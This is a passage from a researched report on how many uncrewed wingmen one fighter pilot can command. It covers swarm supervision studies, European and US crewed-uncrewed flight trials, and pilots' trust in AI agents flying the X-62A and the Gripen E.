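Much larger numbers come from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that sent swarms of small robots into mock towns at US Army training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. At Fort Campbell in November 2021, the swarm had up to 139 drones, 44 ground vehicles and 100 simulated vehicles, though not always all at once. Two commanders shared the shift with the most vehicles, 200 in total.

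The commander sat in a building nearby, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan with several phases, and the commander could choose when to start each one. The commander could also order new tasks, such as searching a particular building, and the software would choose nearby robots with suitable cameras. Drones with low batteries flew home automatically. In an account from Oregon State University, Julie Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

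The fan-out formula shows why this works. If one 12-second order is enough for 20 drones, each drone takes 0.6 seconds of the commander's time. With 60 seconds of neglect time, the limit rises from six to 101. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another OFFSET team, describes a system meant to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles in this way. But the calculation holds only while the same order suits all 20 drones. If each needs its own order, the limit falls back to six.

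The two commanders wore sensors that provided data for estimating their workload every five seconds. Only 3.2 percent of the 12,181 estimates were above the overload threshold, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. According to ZME Science, overload usually came from having to think of new tactics or reconsider assignments, and less from the number of robots.

The workload estimates have a serious gap because they don't include measured visual workload. The eye tracker didn't fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues used an average from an earlier model. That average couldn't rise when there was more to look at, and looking is probably the hardest part of commanding a swarm in virtual reality. Both commanders had also helped develop the system, so a new operator would probably find the job harder.

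### Why a pilot can't borrow these numbers

A swarm commander can stop to study the map for a minute, but a fighter pilot who does that may fly into a missile's range. A threat to the fighter will also usually interrupt whatever the pilot is doing for a wingman.

The OFFSET commanders had help that a pilot in a single-seat fighter wouldn't have. Other team members watched for safety problems and changed batteries, and the person running the workload study passed on radio messages that concerned the commander. In the air-combat model, radio messages pushed the pilot over the threshold.

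Losing a robot also mattered much less. The OFFSET vehicles cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, and the exercise "disabled" many of them early on. The commander could leave one where it was and send another. A CCA costs thousands of times as much, and a fighter with three of them loses a third of its wingmen if one is lost, so the pilot has good reason to pay attention to each one.

Ground trials can still show when a number of wingmen is probably too high. If a supervisor who isn't flying can't manage ten aircraft on separate tasks, a fighter pilot with the same display and tasks is unlikely to do better.

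### From two per fighter to "bigger than we thought"

From 2022, US Air Force leaders, including then-Secretary Frank Kendall, suggested planning for two to five collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) per crewed fighter, with two most likely. In late 2022 the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, recommended six or seven.

In January 2025 Major General Joseph Kunkel, the US Air Force's director of force design, said tests and simulations had shown that the number of uncrewed wingmen one pilot could command was "bigger than we thought". "We thought that it was going to be small ratios," he said. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reports that the exact number is classified.

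Kunkel also said the drones needed less advanced software than the service had expected, because "simple autonomy" with "a little bit of AI sprinkled in" had reduced the pilot's workload enough. This is plausible, since a pilot can more safely ignore a wingman that does a few things predictably than one that does many things unpredictably. But without the number of drones, the missions or any workload measurements, outsiders can't check his claim.

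On the same day, Lockheed Martin's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, told investors that his company could already control up to eight autonomous drones from an F-35. He didn't say what the drones were doing or how much else the pilot had to do. "Control" could mean sending eight drones to eight places or leading them in a fight, which takes much more attention.

The U.S. Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Next Generation Air Dominance* (2023) examined how to divide the work between pilot and AI, but the public summary gives no ratio of uncrewed wingmen to pilots.

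A planning ratio also depends on how many aircraft an air force buys. The roughly 1,000 CCAs that the US Air Force eventually wants would be enough for 500 fighters at two per fighter, or 125 fighters at eight. A service with few fighters and many drones has a reason to want a high ratio, whether or not its pilots can manage that many drones.

### What the limit depends on

Each wingman takes more of the pilot's attention when the wingmen have different tasks. Three wingmen searching neighbouring areas need similar orders, but if one is jamming a radar, another is taking photographs and a third is carrying missiles, the pilot has to recall a different plan and different equipment for each. If this adds eight seconds to each 12-second order, the limit in the first example falls from six wingmen to four.

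Unreliable software can lower the limit even more. Suppose each wingman also has a fault every ten minutes, which the pilot needs two minutes to resolve. Each wingman then takes up a sixth of the pilot's time with routine orders and another fifth with faults, so the limit falls from six wingmen to two. Pilots would probably also spend time checking on wingmen they didn't trust.

*FleetScape* (2026) studied people supervising fleets of inspection drones. In early trials, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control after a collision warning or a lost GPS signal took 38 seconds, including five to work out what was happening. If every interruption had taken that long, one person could have managed about seven drones. The main experiment used fleets of five, ten and 15.

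These calculations use averages, but demands on the pilot are unlikely to come evenly in a fight. If a missile site threatens three wingmen at once and the pilot needs 12 seconds for each, the third waits 24 seconds, during which it flies about 5.6 kilometres at 450 knots. Standing instructions to turn away from a threat would help more than a faster way of giving orders, because all the wingmen could react at once.

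Communications limit how many wingmen a pilot can command. Radio conversations take the pilot's attention away from the wingmen, so an assistant that handled routine messages, or a second crew member, might raise the limit without any change to the wingmen themselves. The data link to a wingman can also fail, and when contact returns, the pilot has to find out what the wingman did in the meantime.

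The right number of wingmen for one pilot can change during a flight. A pilot might lead six to the combat area, since they need little more than a route on the way, and hand three to another pilot before the fighting starts. The handover would take orders and radio calls, so doing it during the fight would add work when the pilots are busiest.

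## Flight trials with fighters and drones in Europe and the United States

Nearly all the evidence on how many wingmen one pilot can command comes from simulators, computer models and ground stations. In the European and American flight trials whose published accounts give a number, nobody in a fighter commanded more than two real drones at once. In some of the European flights that companies presented as fighters teaming with drones, no fighter was in the air, or the fighter's pilot may not have given the drone any orders.

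### An old airliner as a wingman

In 2007 an RAF test pilot commanded four "uncrewed" aircraft from a Tornado fighter in a trial run by QinetiQ, the company that had taken in most of the Cognitive Cockpit team. Three of the aircraft were simulated, and the fourth was a BAC One-Eleven, a former airliner that software could fly. Innovations Report's *World first as fast jet pilot directs multiple unmanned aircraft* notes that a mixed RAF and QinetiQ crew stayed aboard the One-Eleven to monitor safety.

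The pilot, Squadron Leader Andy Blythe, sent the group to look for simulated moving targets on the ground. According to FlightGlobal's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial*, the software divided the work among the aircraft and sent images back to the Tornado. Blythe ranked the targets and authorised the attack, and the aircraft coordinated their own bombing runs.

QinetiQ could adjust how much the drones decided on their own. Jon Platts, who led the research, described the settings at a conference (FlightGlobal, 2006). At one extreme, each drone requested approval for every action. At the other, it chose its own targets and worked out how to attack them, leaving only the final weapon release to the human. Platts expected commanders to change the settings from one campaign to the next, and possibly from day to day.

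Blythe said that managing the group was "no more difficult a demand than operating a sensor like a targeting pod". The comparison is useful, but it is one test pilot's opinion, and a targeting pod can take up a lot of attention. In a two-seat fighter, the person in the back seat often operates it.

It also isn't clear whether Blythe sat in the front or rear cockpit. Platts had said the Tornado's three drone-control displays would go in the rear. The Engineer's *Flight plan* describes the same test pilot flying the Tornado and taking over the One-Eleven mid-flight. QinetiQ wanted to prove the idea for single-seat fighters, so it matters whether someone in the other seat could share the flying.

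### Germany in 2018: five target drones and one small helicopter

In 2018, Airbus began flights over the Baltic in which a "mission group commander" aboard a crewed command aircraft controlled five Do-DT25s, small jet drones that air forces normally use as targets. The drones guided and navigated themselves. Airbus (2018) says the flights tested the radio connections, the commander's interface and the software that let the drones act as a group. The company doesn't name the command aircraft or describe how well the commander coped.

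A helicopter trial at Manching in Bavaria that September is much better documented. Mehling, Viertler and Paul describe it in *Potential of the Unmanned Wingman in Manned-Unmanned Teaming Tested in Flight*. All three worked for ESG, the avionics company that ran the trial for the German armed forces. The crewed aircraft was a modified UH-1D, and the drone was a 150-kilogram helicopter with a video camera.

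The UH-1D carried four people. A safety pilot in the left seat flew it. A test pilot in the right seat acted as mission commander and watched the drone's video on one of his displays. Behind them, a flight test engineer operated the drone from a console while a second engineer supervised.

The commander therefore told the engineer what he wanted, the engineer turned this into a task at the console, and a ground station cleared the task before the drone carried it out. The ground station also monitored the drone while it worked, because the commander couldn't.

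In one exercise, the drone flew ahead to inspect a landing zone, and the crew used its video to plan their approach. In another, the UH-1D joined the drone in formation and came as close as 100 metres for about 20 seconds. The crew felt more comfortable the closer they flew, because they could see small changes in the drone's path and react sooner. Mehling and colleagues nevertheless recommended keeping the two aircraft at different heights, since only the engineer at the console had a collision-avoidance display.

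That reaction may be limited to helicopters. An aircraft flying at 50 knots takes about four seconds to cover 100 metres, while a fighter at 450 knots takes less than half a second.

The trial also showed that watching video from an aircraft that was turning, climbing and banking independently of his own increased the engineer's risk of motion sickness, a problem that a simulator could easily miss. A fighter pilot watching a wingman's video during a hard turn would presumably fare worse. This is a good argument for France's idea of giving the pilot the one fact needed from an image instead of the image itself.

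Two test pilots and four flight test engineers answered survey questions, but Mehling and colleagues give no workload scores. They concluded that one drone carrying a sensor was already useful, but that drones would have to do more of the mission automatically and handle more of their own faults before a pilot could command several.

### A Eurofighter, then a Learjet

German fighters joined the trials in 2020 during Timber Express, an annual air force exercise. Airbus's remote carrier drones used their own data link, which the fighters didn't have, so engineers connected it to Link 16, the standard link already on board the fighters. Eurofighter, the consortium that builds the aircraft, reports that the drones were visible to all the air force's combat aircraft and could receive and execute orders without any modification to the fighters. According to Janes, the fighters involved were Eurofighters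 and Tornados. The drones' reconnaissance results were simulated.

This approach saves a good deal of money and time because nobody has to rebuild a cockpit. But the pilot can probably give only the orders that existing messages and displays allow. Link 16 wasn't designed for the detailed tasks that the Munich group built into its simulator.

The following year, a German Eurofighter in flight assigned tasks, including reconnaissance and electronic warfare, to two Do-DT25 drones in real time, according to Airbus' *Key milestones achieved in manned-unmanned teaming for future air power* (2022). The drones planned their own routes, kept out of prohibited airspace and flew around known threats. Of the European trials so far, this is the closest to a pilot commanding uncrewed wingmen from a fighter. Airbus doesn't say what controls the pilot used, how long an order took or how much attention the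 drones needed afterwards.

In late summer 2022, Airbus staged a larger demonstration over Finland. The "two fighter jets" in Airbus' *European premiere* (2022) were a Learjet 35, a business jet standing in for a fighter, and a simulated aircraft that visitors saw on screens in a tent.

The Learjet's crew commanded five Do-DT25 drones against the air defences of a fictional warlord. Two located his missile sites from their radar signals, and the other three confirmed the positions with cameras. When ground troops then asked for help, the crew of an H145M helicopter took command of one camera drone from the cockpit and received its video directly. A controller on the ground took partial control of another to check the result of the attack.

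The demonstration is good evidence that Airbus's network could hand drones between a jet, a helicopter and a soldier, which is harder than controlling them from one place. But it is weak evidence about fighter pilots, because people in a business jet can work at a console while others fly. Airbus doesn't say how many of the Learjet's crew shared command of the five drones.

### Flying next to a Rafale

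Dassault's experimental stealth drone, nEUROn, has flown with Rafales several times. Its controllers were on the ground during a 2014 formation flight, according to Al Defaiya's *nEUROn Flies in Formation with Rafale and Falcon 7X Jets* (2014). The engineers worried mainly about turbulence between the aircraft and interference with the drone's radio link. Shephard Media's *nEUROn UAV demos in France* also describes the drone as "ground-controlled" in a later display with a Rafale and a Falcon business jet.

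In a more ambitious campaign, announced in February 2020, nEUROn flew with five Rafales and an E-3F radar surveillance aircraft in several tactical arrangements. According to Janes, the French procurement agency wanted to study how to use a stealth drone in operations and how an enemy might defend against one. Neither aim required a Rafale pilot to command the drone, and the agency didn't claim one had. Dassault Aviation's *Programme Milestones* says the company's own teams operated nEUROn during its earlier test campaigns.

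The newest French flight is harder to classify because it is unclear whether the Rafale controlled the drone. In July 2026 Dassault and Harmattan AI announced that a drone had found a radar several dozen kilometres away and sent its position to a Rafale F4, which simulated a strike. The drone carried NAMIB, a sensor the two companies had begun developing only that January. Jennings (2026), in *Dassault, Harmattan AI fly new EW collaborative UAV for Rafale*, writes that the Rafale controlled the drone. The companies' own statement, reprinted in EDR Magazine's *NAMIB, the new electronic warfare payload successfully completes a collaborative flight* (2026), mentions only that the drone passed information to the fighter, which a pilot can receive without commanding the drone.

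### European wingmen without a fighter to lead them

Britain's first jet-to-jet trial, announced in April 2024, also did not use a fighter. A crewed jet took off from Boscombe Down in southern England, flew towards the Hebrides and took control of a Banshee Jet 80 target drone flying at 350 knots, along with several simulated drones. Jennings (2024) identifies the crewed jet as a BAe 146, a small airliner used as a flying laboratory. The drone received orders in Link 16's message format and carried out the mission automatically. A separate safety system could override the drone's software to keep it inside the test area. QinetiQ concluded that front-line fighters could "potentially" control drones in this way.

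No British fighter is publicly known to have controlled a drone in flight yet. BAE and QinetiQ tested controlling drones from a Typhoon, the RAF's version of the Eurofighter, under Project Hera, but Janes reported that the tests took place in a simulated environment. Janes also reported that BAE was still working on the concept in June 2026.

Airbus has meanwhile concentrated on the drones' autonomy. Airbus' *The brain behind the mission* (2026) describes an October 2024 flight in which two Primoco drones shared a surveillance mission under human supervision, without anyone steering them. Airbus (2026) also reports a similar flight before an air-show crowd. In a Spanish Navy exercise, a helicopter carried equipment that lets its crew control a drone in flight (Airbus, 2026), but neither the exercise nor the two drone flights involved a fighter pilot.

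The Valkyrie, an aircraft built by the American company Kratos that Airbus hopes to sell as Germany's first combat wingman, has now flown in Europe too. Airforce Technology's *Airbus and Kratos complete first European flight of U740 Valkyrie* reports a rocket-assisted take-off, speeds up to Mach 0.8 and changes to the mission in flight. Tests with Airbus's own mission software were still to come.

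FlightGlobal's *Airbus prepares Valkyrie pair for ‘UCCA’ mission test alongside Eurofighter for Germany* reports that, for the Eurofighter to lead the Valkyrie, Airbus and the Israeli company Rafael plan to add a communications function to a targeting pod that hangs under the fighter, along with minor changes to the aircraft's electronics. Jennings (2026), in *Airbus DS to fast track CUC-T for Eurofighter*, gives 2029 as the target for turning the Eurofighter into a command aircraft, eight years after one first gave orders to two target drones.

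General Atomics and Anduril are competing for the German order with versions of their American wingmen, as is the German company Helsing, which plans to fly its own design in 2027. In Sweden, the notable recent flights put AI in control of a Gripen E rather than having its pilot command a drone.

### The American sequence

American trials have mostly used real fighters. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in 2025, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58As, the American version of the Valkyrie, in an air-combat training scenario. Hodges's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* doesn't say whether anyone in the F-15E's second seat helped, or what interface either crew used.

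Hodges writes that the flight reduced pilot workload and improved situation awareness, but gives no measurement of either. The baseline for the workload comparison is also unclear. A pilot with two drones normally has more to do than one without drones. The claim is believable if Hodges means that tasking the drones took less effort than steering them.

The next fighter tested was the F-22, which the Air Force has chosen as the first to control CCAs. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet drone that General Atomics uses as a stand-in for its newer wingmen. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025) describes new radios in both aircraft and a computer module in the F-22 that connected the tablet to them. General Atomics paid for the flight, and Breaking Defense (2025)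 reports that Lockheed's Skunk Works led it.

Lockheed Martin (2025) says the pilot told the drone to "execute a specific mission profile". If engineers had loaded that profile before take-off, the pilot's role was closer to starting a preset program than to leading a wingman. The company doesn't say whether the pilot could change the profile.

In a separate test, with the F-35 parked, its pilot used a tablet to send commands through low-orbit satellites to an MQ-20 drone in flight. AviationPros' *GA-ASI and USAF Conduct Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming Demonstration with MQ-20 Avenger* reports that the drone manoeuvred, changed its route and sent the F-35 the positions that other aircraft were broadcasting. The test showed that a pilot could command a wingman beyond the range of a direct radio link. It did not show how much work this would be in flight, because the pilot was not also flying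 the fighter.

An F-22 and an MQ-20 flew together again in February 2026, this time at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilot could send the drone to new waypoints, set up a combat air patrol and order it to engage simulated enemy aircraft. According to Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026), the drone used its own sensors to make some decisions and exchanged messages with the fighter throughout.

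In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, the prototype of one of the two wingmen that the Air Force has ordered, instead of a stand-in. The same type had already carried out a live-fire test in July. The pilot gave broad instructions, which the single drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) lists six participating organisations, including an operational test squadron and the unit that is working out how to use CCAs.

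The Air Force hasn't disclosed which manoeuvres or tasks the drone performed, or which autonomy software flew it, according to Airforce Technology. "Attack that aircraft" and "fly a circle over there" are both broad instructions, but the first leaves far more decisions to the software.

### Why the tablet was awkward

A tablet is the quickest way to put drone controls in an existing fighter because engineers can change the tablet's software without changing the fighter's own software, which can take years to test. John Clark, then head of Skunk Works, said in 2024 that touch interfaces might be "the fastest way to begin experimentation", but he doubted they would be the final answer.

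Michael Atwood of General Atomics had tried one in a jet. In a podcast quoted in TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, he said it was "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons and think about the drone.

The difficulty comes partly from having to follow the same fight on separate displays. The fighter's displays show the situation around the fighter, while the tablet shows where the drone is and what it is doing. To order an attack, the pilot has to find the target on the fighter's displays, find it again on the tablet and work out when the drone could reach it. While doing this, the pilot has one hand off the controls and is looking inside the cockpit. At 450 knots, the fighter travels more than a kilometre in five seconds.

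In an earlier Skunk Works test, the person using the touchscreen sat in the back seat of an L-39 training jet and could leave the flying to the pilot in front, which isn't possible in the single-seat F-22.

An integrated interface would show the wingman on the same map as everything else, so the pilot would have only one picture to keep in mind. It would also let the pilot give common orders with buttons on the stick and throttle. Integration alone would not make commanding easy, since the touch menus in Munich were part of the cockpit and still took several taps.

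Accounts differ on whether the F-22 had such an interface in February 2026. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* (2026) says that government software running on the fighter replaced the tablet. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* says only that the F-22 sent its orders through Autonodyne's Bashi Pilot Vehicle Interface. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and US Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming with MQ-20 Avenger*, the parked F-35 also used Bashi, and its pilot was holding a tablet. Air Force Times says Bashi was aboard the drone. The software on the F-22 had evidently changed since October, but the pilot may still have been using a separate screen.

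| Trial | Who gave the orders | Aircraft commanded | Interface | Left to the drones | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2007 | Test pilot in a Tornado | One crewed stand-in, three simulated | Built-in displays | Sharing out the search and coordinating attacks | The pilot's opinion |
| Baltic, 2018 | Commander in an unnamed crewed aircraft | Five Do-DT25s | Not described | Guidance, navigation and group flying | General account |
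| Manching, 2018 | Test pilot in a UH-1D, through an engineer | One small helicopter | Console behind the cockpit | Flying the assigned task | Flight paths and crew comments |
| Timber Express, 2020 | Eurofighters and Tornados | Number not given | Existing Link 16 equipment | Carrying out orders | Connection worked |
| Timber Express, 2021 | Eurofighter in flight | Two Do-DT25s | Not described | Route planning and avoiding known threats | Tasks performed |
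| Finland, 2022 | Learjet crew; helicopter crew for one drone | Five Do-DT25s | Not described | Not described | Mission completed |
| Britain, 2024 | BAe 146 | One Banshee, several simulated | Messages in Link 16 format | Carrying out the mission | Mission completed |
| Eglin, 2025 | Pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E | Two XQ-58As each | Not described | Not described | Workload claim without figures |
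| Nevada, October 2025 | F-22 pilot | One MQ-20 | Tablet | Flying a mission profile | Connection worked |
| Parked F-35 | F-35 pilot on the ground | One MQ-20 | Tablet and satellite link | Manoeuvring to order | Tasks performed |
| Edwards, February 2026 | F-22 pilot | One MQ-20 | Bashi; accounts differ on the tablet | Some decisions from its own sensors | Tasks performed |
| October 2026 | F-22 pilot | One YFQ-44A | Not described | Turning broad orders into manoeuvres | Tasks performed, not specified |

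### What a staged success leaves out

In six of these trials, someone clearly gave orders from a fighter in flight: the Tornado, the Eurofighter in 2021, the pair at Eglin and the three F-22 flights. Together they show, as no simulator could, that a fighter can send an order to a drone of a different make and that the drone's software can carry it out. This took years of work on radios, message formats and flight safety.

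The trials show much less about reliability. A system that works on ten out of ten flights could still have a true failure rate as high as 26 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit. These programmes have announced only one or a few flights at a time, and companies are more likely to publicise flights that worked.

The published accounts describe no trials under enemy jamming. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists electronic interference and lost communications among the things the Air Force still has to test with the YFQ-44A. Jamming would delay orders and could also force choices that pilots don't face in a demonstration with a good link. If a pilot sends a wingman to attack a missile site and the link fails before the wingman confirms, the pilot doesn't know whether to send a second aircraft, which might get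 in the first one's way, or to wait while the site stays active.

The accounts don't describe a drone being shot down, misunderstanding an order or reporting a task complete when it wasn't. Finland's mission included a sudden request for help, but it was scripted. In Collins's 2022 sales demonstration, the pilot mostly reassigned work after losses, but this hasn't been publicly tested in the live flights.

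Other people also did part of the commander's job. In Britain a crew aboard the One-Eleven monitored it, and at Manching the ground station checked each order and monitored the drone. These precautions were sensible with experimental aircraft, but they allowed the pilot to stop thinking about the drone, which a pilot alone over enemy territory could not do.

The fighter trials also used only one or two drones, fewer than the numbers at which the models in the previous section predict trouble, and the published accounts give no workload figures. This lack of figures is the easiest gap to close. An F-22 pilot could fill in the TLX questionnaire, as Boeing's helicopter crews did, after flying with no drone, one drone and two, and the fighter could record how long each order took. The US Air Force says it will use data from the October flight to develop its software, so it may already be collecting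 some of this. It has a fair reason not to publish how many drones overload its pilots, since an enemy could use that information. But until someone releases such figures, outsiders can judge the workload only from Blythe's comparison with a targeting pod and Atwood's complaint about the tablet.

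## Trust in AI air-combat agents: the X-62A and Gripen E flights

An F-22 pilot who sends a drone to attack a target must decide how closely to watch it. Checking every move takes attention away from the fight, but a pilot who doesn't check may miss a mistake. Test pilots in the United States and Sweden have faced the same decision aboard fighters flown by AI agents (here, programs that choose and fly the manoeuvres).

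Automation bias, which Dudek's critiquing software was meant to reduce, can lead a pilot to attack a friendly aircraft because the display marks it as hostile, or to overlook an enemy because the display didn't flag it. The opposite problem is disuse, which *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) defines as not using automation when one should. Glenn Taylor worked at SoarTech, which measured pilots' trust for DARPA. Trust calibration aims to reduce both problems by matching a pilot's reliance on the automation to its reliability.

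### An adviser that is right 95 percent of the time

Suppose a cockpit assistant labels unknown aircraft as friendly or hostile and is right 95 percent of the time. In 20 of every 1,000 cases, the aircraft is a friendly one coming home damaged, off its planned route and with a dead radio, and in those cases the assistant is right only 60 percent of the time. The pilot, working alone, would be right 80 percent of the time in any situation.

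| What the pilot does | Right in 980 ordinary cases | Right in 20 damaged-aircraft cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the assistant | 938 | 12 | 950 |
| Always ignores it | 784 | 16 | 800 |
| Follows it except with damaged aircraft | 938 | 16 | 954 |

A pilot who knows when to overrule the assistant gets only four more answers right in every 1,000, so the problem is easy to miss in an average. But in each of those four cases, the pilot might otherwise have shot down a friendly aircraft. A pilot who ignores the assistant altogether gets 150 fewer answers right.

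The pilot won't learn the difference quickly from experience. Of the assistant's 50 errors, 42 occur in ordinary cases, so most of the mistakes the pilot sees are no evidence that damaged aircraft are a special danger.

Taylor uses a test that compares three numbers for the situation at hand: the agent's actual reliability, the pilot's estimate of it, and the pilot's own chance of success. Pilots over-trust the agent when they think it is better than they are but it is actually worse. With a damaged aircraft, the agent is 60 percent reliable and the pilot's own chance of success is 80 percent, so a pilot who relies on the agent's 95 percent average is over-trusting it. If a near miss then makes the pilot lower the estimate to 70 percent for every situation, the pilot will under-trust the agent in ordinary cases, where it is right 96 percent of the time.

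Researchers can calculate the agent's reliability only if they have enough examples of each situation, and they have to infer the pilot's estimate of it from questionnaires or behaviour. The most direct behavioural measures are the rates at which pilots accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. A pilot who accepts all advice scores 100 percent on the first and zero on the second. Researchers can't measure the second rate in an experiment where the agent is never wrong.

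### DARPA's dogfights

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to develop software that pilots would trust to fly while they managed the wider battle. It chose dogfighting as the test problem. ACE included the five simulated dogfights that an AI program won in 2020.

The software moved to a real aircraft in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four developers loaded their agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. They flew somewhat differently than in simulation, as DARPA had expected, but DARPA didn't describe the differences. According to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), ACE shared these 12 flights with an Air Force laboratory programme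 whose agents fought at longer range.

In September 2023 the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot, in what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such test in the air. The engineers started with defensive manoeuvres. According to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, which counts 21 test flights, they worked up to passes at 1,200 miles per hour with the other aircraft less than half a mile away, a distance covered in under a second and a half at that speed.

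Officials withheld the win-loss record on national security grounds. Colonel James Valpiani of the Test Pilot School told Breaking Defense and other reporters only that the agents "performed well in general", so people outside the programme cannot tell whether the AI was the better pilot.

Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI independently of its software, but Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents stayed within the tests' safety limits. It is weaker evidence that a mission commander could trust them, because a safety pilot's main job is to watch the machine and be ready to take over. A mission commander would be watching something else and might not notice when to intervene.

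In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A while agents responded to a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. By flying, Kendall showed confidence in the whole arrangement, including the safety pilot behind him.

Later tests gave the agents other tasks. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes a late 2025 flight in which an agent steered the X-62A away from a simulated surface-to-air missile. Aerospace America quotes a participant who found one of these flights "extremely nauseating". The ESG engineer in the German helicopter trial had a similar problem. A pilot who feels sick because the aircraft turns without warning will be a poor commander, however well the aircraft flies.

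Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (August 2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target in eight flights, using data from an operational sensor. Even if all 27 succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10 percent, by the calculation used for the drone trials.

AI has also begun flying ordinary F-16s fitted with a conversion kit. The pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control, according to DARPA (2026). Valpiani, by then a general running the next DARPA programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how far people can trust combat AI in a real war.

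### Where the pilot looks

ACE also tried to measure trust directly. At the University of Iowa, Air Force test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 training jets with sensors that recorded their physical responses. *Automating Flight Control* explains that the AI generated control inputs, which a safety pilot then carried out.

The researchers recorded where the pilot's head and eyes pointed. A pilot who keeps looking outside at the opponent while the software is flying may not trust it, while one who looks down and manages the battle probably trusts it more.

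Gaze is ambiguous, though. A pilot may look outside because the fight is interesting, because watching the horizon helps with nausea, or because the agent is about to do something dangerous. Where the pilot looks also depends on the phase of the fight. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a thesis from the same laboratory, Thompson (2022) investigated how factors such as the distance between the aircraft affect the pilot's workload while an agent flies. A researcher who ignores such factors could mistake the effect of a close pass for a loss of trust.

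DARPA also considered a measure from self-driving cars, the distance travelled between human interventions. It is seriously flawed as a measure of calibration, because a complacent pilot who never intervenes would score perfectly until the aircraft crashed.

The most useful Iowa result comes from *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026). Participants did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres while an agent was supposedly flying. In some runs, an "attention calibration system" helped them divide their attention between the tasks and the agent. With it, they performed better, trusted the agent more and had a lower workload.

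The better performance and lower workload are encouraging because flying in a real jet is much closer to the job than sitting in a laboratory. The rise in trust is harder to interpret, since more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it, and someone other than the agent was controlling these aircraft. Showing that the system calibrates trust would require an agent that sometimes flies badly and pilots who trust it less when it does.

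### A cue to fire

Sweden's flights added a decision about weapons. The Swedish defence procurement agency, FMV, funded the work under Project Beyond. The aircraft maker Saab put Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, into a Gripen E fighter. Jennings's *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI* describes the project as part of Saab's effort to reduce pilot workload with software it can update in days or weeks.

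Centaur first flew on 28 May 2025. On its third flight, on 3 June, it faced a human-piloted Gripen D in a series of engagements beyond visual range. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) gives the fullest account. The Gripen E's sensors tracked the opponent, and Centaur flew the manoeuvres, then cued the pilot to fire simulated missiles. A radar surveillance aircraft supported both sides. The team varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and sometimes cut off the command data to see whether Centaur could manage without it.

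Accounts differ on how much Centaur did. Saab's press release, reprinted in Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), says that the aircraft gave control to Centaur and that Centaur cued the pilot. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says Centaur "issued fire commands". Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* (2025) says that a pilot followed Centaur's commands and that the first two tests ran through a simulator. Saab's version is the most direct evidence. By that account, the manoeuvring was highly automated, but the firing decision stayed at level four on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the system makes a recommendation.

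The Gripen E has only one seat, so the pilot who would take over if Centaur failed also received the cue. This is closer to a real mission than the X-62A flights, and it makes the cue harder to judge. A pilot who flew the approach knows how the opponent has been behaving, but one who was busy with other tasks while Centaur flew may know little more than the cue itself. The easiest response is then to press the button. If no cue appears, the pilot may also let a good shot pass.

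Saab's Johan Segertoft said that the pilot "is still the commander of the aircraft" and that the agent frees up thinking for other jobs. How much it frees up depends on how much attention the pilot spends checking the agent. The companies have published no scores, workload measurements or counts of wrong cues. Antoine Bordes of Helsing said that the agent, Centaur, gained the equivalent of about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours. That figure measures how much Centaur practised, not how often it was right, and any error in the simulator would have affected all of that practice.

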